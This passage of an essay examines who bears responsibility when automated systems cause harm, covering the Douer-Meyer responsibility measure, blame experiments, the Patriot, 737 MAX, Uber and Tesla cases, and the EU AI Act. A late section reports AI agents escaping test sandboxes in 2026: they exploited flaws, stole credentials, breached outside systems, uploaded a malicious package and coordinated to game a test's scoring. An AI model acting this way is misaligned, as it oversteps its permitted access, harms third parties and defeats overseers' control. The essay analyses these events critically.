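Douer and Meyer's model puts a number on how much of an outcome is due to the person rather than the automation. Let *Y* be the machine's recommendation, *X* the person's choice, and *Z* what finally happens. If the person has the final word, *Z* is the same as *X*, and the human share is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*) = [*H*(*X*, *Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*).

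*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has none. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once we know the machine's recommendation. The human share ranges from 0, when the recommendation fully determines the outcome, to 1, when knowing the recommendation does not reduce our uncertainty about the outcome.

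Suppose a pump recommends "give" half the time and "hold" the other half, and a nurse follows either recommendation nine times in ten. The nurse's own choices then also divide equally between the two, so *H*(*X*) = 1. Once we know the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47.

The nurse's share is 47%, although the nurse overrules the pump only one time in ten. If the nurse overrules it one time in 100, the share falls to about 8%.

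The formula does not measure whether the nurse overrules the pump wisely. A nurse who ignores the pump and tosses a coin has a share of 100%. A nurse who always does the opposite of what the pump recommends has a share of zero, because the recommendation still determines the outcome, even though this nurse clearly makes a difference. So the formula is better at detecting when a supervisor simply approves the machine's recommendations than at measuring control.

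Douer and Meyer also give little weight to the distinction between being in the loop and being on it. They point out that a person can have the same share in either position, given the same information and decisions. They leave out time pressure, which could matter a lot in practice.

Douer and Meyer assume, when they calculate the share a person *should* have, that the person is rational, knows how accurate the machine is and makes the best use of its advice. In the experiment with 60 students, they compared this share with the one they measured from the students' behaviour, and afterwards asked the students how much they had contributed.

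| Student | Machine | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model predicted the pattern well, except that weak students with a strong machine contributed almost four times the share they should have. Even so, they felt less responsible than anyone else. In general, students based their sense of responsibility more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they had contributed.

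In a second experiment, 30 weak students used two strong machines. One was set to weigh the two kinds of mistake much as the students did. The other was set so strictly against passing defective items that it gave a red light to 65% of the good ones. The calculated share rose from 12% with the first machine to 73% with the second, and the measured share rose from 43% to 85%. People have good reason to rely less on a machine whose designer weighed the possible mistakes differently than they do, even if it is better than they are at telling items apart. If the pump's engineer is far more worried about low blood sugar than a wearer is, the wearer may sensibly overrule the pump quite often.

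### An operator with no share at all

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor indicates that one of the factory's 30 milk tanks is empty, an operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports that a tank is empty when it still holds milk. About one alert in 4,000 is false.

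Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about 90% of the time. But false alerts are so rare that even when an operator thinks there is still milk in the tank, the alert is right 99.775% of the time. Flushing a tank that holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and going to check an empty one costs 750. For an operator who suspects a false alert, the expected costs are:

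- Flush: 0.00225 × 5,040 ≈ 11 shekels
- Check: 0.99775 × 750 ≈ 748 shekels

The operator should therefore always flush the tank. The sensor then settles what happens, and the operator's calculated share is zero.

The researchers described to five people at the factory a case in which an operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the operator in the case had little responsibility. The shift supervisor, quality manager and finance chief held the operator in the case fully responsible, and a production worker largely agreed with them. Five people are too few to show how managers in general think.

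Their view is not obviously wrong, either. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank lasts about four hours. With these costs, checking is worthwhile once the chance that the tank holds milk exceeds about 13%, and a call to the supervisor would have shown that the chance was much higher. But the factory gets about 144 alerts a day, and nobody could call about every one. Whether the operator was at fault depends on whether this alert gave any reason to call, and we can't tell that from the operator's average share.

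Someone with a small share can therefore deserve serious blame. For example, a nurse who almost always follows the pump has a tiny share. If one night the nurse sees the wearer sweating and confused, recognises the signs of low blood sugar, and approves more insulin anyway, the nurse is badly at fault, even though this decision hardly changes the nurse's average share. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, developed further measures for a single past event. These still measure a person's causal contribution, whereas blame also depends on what the person knew and had a duty to do.

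The model also compares the operator only with the automation. Whoever chose a sensor that fails this way, or decided not to fit a second one, counts as part of the automation. So when the operator's share is zero, the sensor system has the whole share, but the model does not identify which people must answer for it. The pump's engineer also counts as part of the automation, since the dosing rule *f* produces the recommendation *Y*.

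Onlookers seem to take too little account of how good a machine is when they judge its user's responsibility. In the experiment with 30 pairs, the students doing the task rated their own responsibility at 4.5 out of 7 with the weak machine and 2.5 with the strong one. The students watching them gave ratings of 4.2 and 3.1, a smaller difference between the two machines.

### Whom people blame when they read about an accident

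Researchers who study blame usually ask people to read a short story about an accident and rate how much blame everyone involved deserves. The ratings are evidence of what people believe about responsibility, but those beliefs can be wrong.

McManus and Rutchick, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Attribution of Moral Responsibility*, came close to testing the milder reading of control. Their participants read about a fatal accident involving either an ordinary car or a self-driving one. In some versions the manufacturer had programmed the self-driving car's behaviour, and in others the owner had. Participants blamed the owner less when the car was in full control, unless the owner had programmed it. So people seem to hold someone responsible for setting a machine's behaviour in advance, even if that person did nothing at the moment of the crash. However, the owner was also in the car and had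 chosen how it would behave in an unavoidable accident, a more specific choice than any the pump's engineer made.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, studied how people assign blame when a car has two drivers, one to drive and the other to step in if necessary. In the first of their five studies, 786 people read about a car that killed a pedestrian. When one driver was on course to avoid the pedestrian and the other wrongly took over, people blamed the one who took over, whether it was a human or a machine. When the main driver made a mistake and the other failed to correct it, people blamed humans about 17 points more than machines on a 100-point scale.

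They also blamed the machine side, meaning the car or the company that made it, less when a human shared control:

- Machine drives, second machine fails to correct it: 68
- Machine drives, human fails to correct it: 57
- Human drives, machine fails to correct it: 53

Some of this reduction is reasonable, because the maker's machines make both mistakes when both drivers are machines, but only one when one driver is human. A second study compared shared control with a car that had only a machine driver, so the maker's machine made one mistake in each case. For the same mistake, blame for the machine side was 76 when the machine drove alone and 60 when a human was supposed to be watching it.

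The extra blame for humans is less certain than the title suggests. It was about 17 points in the first two studies but under 3 in the largest, which had 2,000 participants. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and war. People blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, when people blamed one agent more, they blamed the other less. If that is typical, adding a person who can make mistakes may reduce the blame on the machine, even if people have no bias against humans.

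Similarly, *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that people held a supervisor more responsible when an AI system was supervised than when it was completely autonomous. They held the other people and organisations connected with the system more responsible when it was autonomous.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named a problem in which the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person who absorbs the blame protects the system and the people who made it.

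Extra blame for humans doesn't by itself show that this has happened, because some supervisors really are careless. The blame must also be out of proportion to what the person could have done. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* tested this more directly. Participants read about Robyn, the driver of a partly automated car, and rated how aware of the situation she would be, whether she could take control successfully, and how responsible she, the car and the manufacturer were. They recognised that automation had made it harder for her to avoid the crash, but still blamed her most.

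In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), David Abbink, who studies how people and robots work together, describes similar findings from driving simulations. He thinks people don't realise how much automation affects a driver's ability to step in, and suggests informing the public better and changing driver training. Information alone may not be enough, though, since the participants who were asked about Robyn did recognise the problem.

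If the nearest person is blamed regardless, careful and careless designers may be treated much the same. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two relevant experiments with 780 people in total. They read about Astra, an AI system that decides how urgently hospital patients need treatment. Astra wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. They rated Astra, a nurse who operated it, the hospital's IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

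In the first experiment, 260 people rated the nurse almost the same whether the nurse was in the loop or on it, but very differently when the nurse was out of the loop. So their ratings depended on whether anyone was supervising, but not much on how.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether Astra met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions. When it did not, people put more blame on the IT staff and the board. The effects were statistically clear but modest, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board. Ratings for the nurse did not noticeably change. People therefore seem to blame the designers for bad design without blaming the operator any less.

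Because the stories varied tracking and tracing together, it is unclear whether people reacted to the system ignoring relevant reasons or to nobody properly understanding it. A sharper test would keep the machine and the harm the same and change only what the designer had done. For example, the pump's engineer could have read the sensor's data sheet in one story and neglected to read it in the other.

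These results also suggest that firms have a bad incentive. Suppose the pump's maker adds a "confirm" button, and the wearer, half asleep, presses it for every dose. The doses stay the same, including the bad one at 3:05. But if the public reacts like the people in these experiments, it will blame the wearer more and the firm less, so the firm benefits even if the button never prevents a seizure.

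## Accidents and court cases in which designers had to answer

Even when the wearer pressed "confirm", a court can ask who designed the button and what else the firm could have done. It rarely has to decide whether anyone controlled the machine when it did harm.

### What the law asks instead of control

A wearer who has a seizure can sue the pump's maker for negligence or under strict product liability, and the state can prosecute if it suspects a crime.

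| Kind of case | What the maker's opponent usually has to prove | Does it matter who controlled the dose at 3:05? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | The pump had a defect, and the defect caused the seizure | No |
| Negligence | The maker did not take reasonable care, and this caused the seizure | No, because the carelessness can lie in the design or the testing |
| Criminal prosecution | Someone knew of the danger or intended harm, though extreme carelessness is sometimes enough | Not by itself |

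Strict liability applies most strictly to manufacturing defects. If a pump leaves the factory with a cracked valve, the firm has to pay however careful everyone was. A bad design is harder to judge because every pump has it, so the court needs something else to compare it with. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law, the test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. Courts in some states, including Florida, ask instead whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the Restatement's test, a design claim is close to a negligence claim.

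Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). The case happened to be about supervision. A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man who should have been on board was ashore. Hand reasoned that an owner is at fault for omitting a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the size of the loss. He found the barge's owner partly at fault.

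Each wearer of the very reliable pump has about a 1% chance of a harmful error per year. Suppose, with invented prices, that such an error costs $20,000 on average. A better sensor that halved the risk would save 0.005 × $20,000 = $100 per wearer a year. By Hand's test, the firm is negligent if it leaves out a sensor that costs $30 a year, but not one that costs $500. A nurse who caught every error would save $200 a year but cost far more. So negligence law treats supervision as one precaution among others, and a designer can take reasonable care without it.

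Control matters under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A maker can usually escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that was still within its control. A firm that can update its products but doesn't is therefore more exposed to liability than one that can't.

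### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) attributes the Tornado's loss partly to the rules the Patriot's computer used to recognise missiles that home in on radar. The rules were based on missiles from all over the world, rather than those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land fitted them.

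The crew saw a symbol for a missile heading straight at them and had about a minute to decide. The Tornado did not respond to the battery's identification signal, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about the other aircraft nearby. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

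Accounts of the second shootdown disagree about whether anybody decided to fire. Hawley (2017), who worked on the system for more than 35 years as an army psychologist, writes in *Patriot Wars* that after the Tornado's loss, commanders kept their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a launch. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the military's own summary, according to which two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile and the centre ordered the launch. If Hawley is right, the officer had the power to hold fire and gave it up without realising.

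Nobody received much punishment. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the American inquiry into the Tornado found no negligence by the crew. Hawley says an army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the second case, which Hawley thought unfair and a clear example of hindsight bias. In December 2004, a military spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

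SpaceNews reported that Raytheon, which builds the Patriot, said an official review had confirmed that the system performed as designed. That may well be true, and it exposes a weakness in the idea of control by design, because the computer correctly applied its rules to the Tornado even though nobody who wrote them intended them to cover such an aircraft.

American law also protects makers of military equipment. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew about and the government did not. This rule resembles Sparrow's view that responsibility passes to a deployer who was fairly warned.

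The army, which deployed the Patriot, bore much of the responsibility. The official review, by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the system a substantial success against missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and stopped eight and probably the ninth. But its largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, and those nine missiles came amid about 41,000 friendly flights. Hawley had warned from inside the army in 1992, eleven years earlier, that the automatic mode would cause trouble, and the army afterwards gave its crews less training. *Machine Failing* (2024) places more of the blame on procurement officials and contractors, whose software choices made the crews likely to fail.

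Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, studied 28 air-defence systems and four systems involved in shootdowns, including the Patriot. They conclude that human control over particular targets has become meaningless in some situations. A Patriot crew in automatic mode has only a veto, which it must use within seconds. Nobody had properly explained the system's known weaknesses to the crews of 2003. Bode and Watts hold that the most important control is at the moment of use, by people who understand the weapon and the situation and can question the weapon's choices.

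The evidence is strong against the view that having a crew like this amounts to control. It is weaker as a case for supervision over design, because most of the crews' problems came from broad recognition rules, training and missing equipment, which were all settled before they went on duty. Tighter recognition rules might have saved the Tornado without any change in the crew's role.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

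Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals.

On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, a badly calibrated sensor read about 21 degrees too high, which caused Boeing's MCAS software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The captain pulled it back up more than twenty times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Two cockpit switches would have stopped MCAS. The crew that flew the same plane the day before had used them, with help from an off-duty pilot, although none of them knew that MCAS existed. Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about three seconds.

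After this crash, Boeing told pilots how to respond. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew had much of the information they needed, but not enough time or strength to regain control. They used the switches, but the plane was flying so fast that they could not move the tail back by hand. When they turned the power on again, MCAS pushed the nose down, and 157 people died.

MCAS responded to each false reading as Boeing had programmed it to. An engineer who knew the rule and the reading could have predicted the result, but the Lion Air pilots could not. Boeing relied on pilots as well as its design, expecting them to act as supervisors if MCAS went wrong, but it withheld what they needed to do so. An engineer would be in the same position if they gave the insulin pump a hidden function and counted on wearers to notice when it failed.

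The criminal charge against Boeing was conspiracy to defraud the government, so the case concerned the company's honesty rather than its control of MCAS. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the aviation regulator about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines and victims' families. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022. A judge dismissed the charge against the company in November 2025 at the government's request.

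In the civil cases over the Ethiopian crash, Boeing admitted that the plane had been unsafe, accepted that it had to compensate the families, and agreed not to blame the pilots. In return, the families gave up any claim to punitive damages, which courts award to punish rather than to compensate. Boeing has paid a great deal of money over the design, but nobody has gone to prison for it.

### The Uber test car

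In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reported in 2019 that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. Uber's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

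The designers had also made the car depend on human supervision. They built in a one-second delay before it would respond to an emergency, to avoid sudden braking for false alarms, and disabled the manufacturer's emergency brakes while the software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, the person behind the wheel, was supposed to step in, but she was looking at a television programme on her phone until about a second before the crash.

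The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and thought that an attentive driver would probably have avoided it. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had recently cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings.

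The prosecutor who reviewed Uber's role found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family.

Vasquez had a real chance to prevent the death and a clear duty to watch the road, so her case is not a perfect example of a moral crumple zone, though it can look like one. The objection is to how the case ended for everyone else. Criminal liability generally requires a guilty state of mind, which is easier to find in a driver with a phone than in a group of engineers and managers who each made a defensible choice. By settling, Uber avoided a trial at which a jury might have compared the engineers' and managers' share of the fault with Vasquez's.

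### The Benavides verdict on Tesla's Autopilot

A Florida jury did make such a comparison in August 2025. George McGee had been driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, which can keep a car in its lane and hold its speed but needs an attentive driver, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

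McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla's lawyers said he had accepted responsibility from the start. The plaintiffs blamed decisions Tesla had made long before the crash. Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million* reports that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that the plaintiffs' lawyer said even the name misled people about what the system could do. In a 2016 film, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The footage later turned out to be staged.

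The jury gave Tesla 33% of the fault and McGee 67%. It set the loss at about $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone:

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million.

The jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault, but Tesla owes about three-quarters of the total award. The law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla* calls the verdict the first in America to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

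Legal shares of fault have to add up to 100%, so a larger share for Tesla would have meant a smaller one for McGee. Moral responsibility need not be divided this way, as the case of the mafia boss and the assassin suggests. But the verdict at least shows that a jury can find a careless supervisor mainly at fault and still hold the designer liable for inviting the carelessness, without having to find that the designer was controlling the car.

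Tesla has appealed the verdict, and U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In February 2026, the trial judge said the evidence "more than supported" the verdict. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, since the jury mainly blamed the driver. The Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026) reported that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Three times Tesla's own share of the compensation would be just under $130 million.

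The argument in the Chamber's brief that matters most for other designers is that the verdict would force car makers to add safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the appeal court agrees, a designer could defend a product by showing that competitors' products were no safer. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but Electrek notes that its sponsor can reintroduce it.

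### AI agents that left their tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were meant to stay inside closed test environments. According to KQED, they exploited an unknown flaw in a service, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and then used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents had reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test.

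METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. In a short summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board. The agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

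This weakens the argument that limits set in advance can replace supervision, because a limit gives a designer control only if the machine cannot remove it. A machine usually can't undo a physical limit such as its range, but a sandbox is software, and these agents were good at attacking software.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. A partner company had built the tests. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database.

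Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now says its models were also at fault, because they explained away evidence that the systems were real and pursued their task recklessly. It had reported milder forms of both behaviours in earlier models, but had never tested a model in the kind of situation that brought out the more serious forms, an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

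The company also admits a mistake in training Mythos 5. It had exercises that taught the model to accept failure when a task was impossible, but it left them out of the final version, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy and partly because employees found the version without them much more usable. It now thinks this omission probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Few firms publish this much about a bad design decision, but this is still the company's account of its own conduct. METR has agreed to investigate these incidents too.

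In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states had already demanded an explanation from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). No court has ruled on California's allegations.

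Much will depend on how precisely OpenAI had to foresee the harm. It could hardly have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but it is much easier to argue that a company should expect capable agents to look for a way out of a test they can't pass honestly. If the state is right about the safeguards, OpenAI can't defend itself by saying it had lost control of the agents, because failing to keep control would itself be the fault.

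### How the EU's AI Act divides oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives people duties of oversight before any harm occurs, whereas lawsuits assign fault afterward. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and distinguishes the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it.

The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

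Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting, without adopting either reading of control. The Act therefore does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other features, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But someone must always be able to step in, so a provider can't rely on good design alone. Providers must also keep collecting evidence about how their systems perform after sale, so they can't stop checking a system once they have sold it.

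Uber's case makes it easy to imagine how this division of duties could fail. A provider could supply a good stop button and a deployer could assign a trained person to use it, but that person could still be asleep or overwhelmed when it was needed. The Act requires the provider to consider this risk in advance, but courts will have to decide how much consideration is enough.

An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An insulin pump would probably belong to the second group if its dosing rule counts as AI.

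### What case reports leave out

Investigators write reports when something has gone wrong. They don't investigate a pump that gave the right dose while its designer wasn't monitoring it, so a collection of accidents contains the failures of unmonitored systems and almost none of their successes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators study 100 serious pump accidents and find that nobody was supervising the pump in 80 of them. That sounds damning. But if 950,000 wearers have unsupervised pumps and 50,000 have supervised ones, the rates are:

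- Unsupervised: 80 ÷ 950,000 ≈ 8 accidents per 100,000 wearers
- Supervised: 20 ÷ 50,000 = 40 accidents per 100,000 wearers

The unsupervised pumps look five times safer. Even this might mislead, if doctors arrange supervision mainly for the sickest patients.

The Patriot's record also depends on what one counts. Two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft, but there were 41,000 friendly flights, so it hit about one in 20,000. Anthropic, unusually, publishes such totals for its incidents. It found the first three, which involved six runs, in a search of about 141,000 transcripts from tests where it thought Claude could have reached the internet. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of all kinds found only one more incident of similar severity, which the company had already identified. Driverless taxi fleets, which record their miles as well as their crashes, allow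 a much better comparison.

Court cases are an even more selective sample. Companies often settle the claims they expect to lose, as Uber did, so the public never sees the evidence, and prosecutors choose whom to charge. Verdicts also depend on local law, so the same crash might have led to a different award in a state with another test for defects.

These cases also do not cleanly test whether someone can control a system through design alone. The designers of the Patriot, the 737 MAX, the Uber car and the Tesla all relied on a person who was in position to intervene. Those cases are therefore better evidence about designers who relied on a supervisor without equipping or checking on them than about designers who built a machine to work safely alone. The AI agents come closer, since they worked for hours or days without anyone stopping them, but neither company had shown beforehand that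 its agents would behave reliably outside the sandbox.
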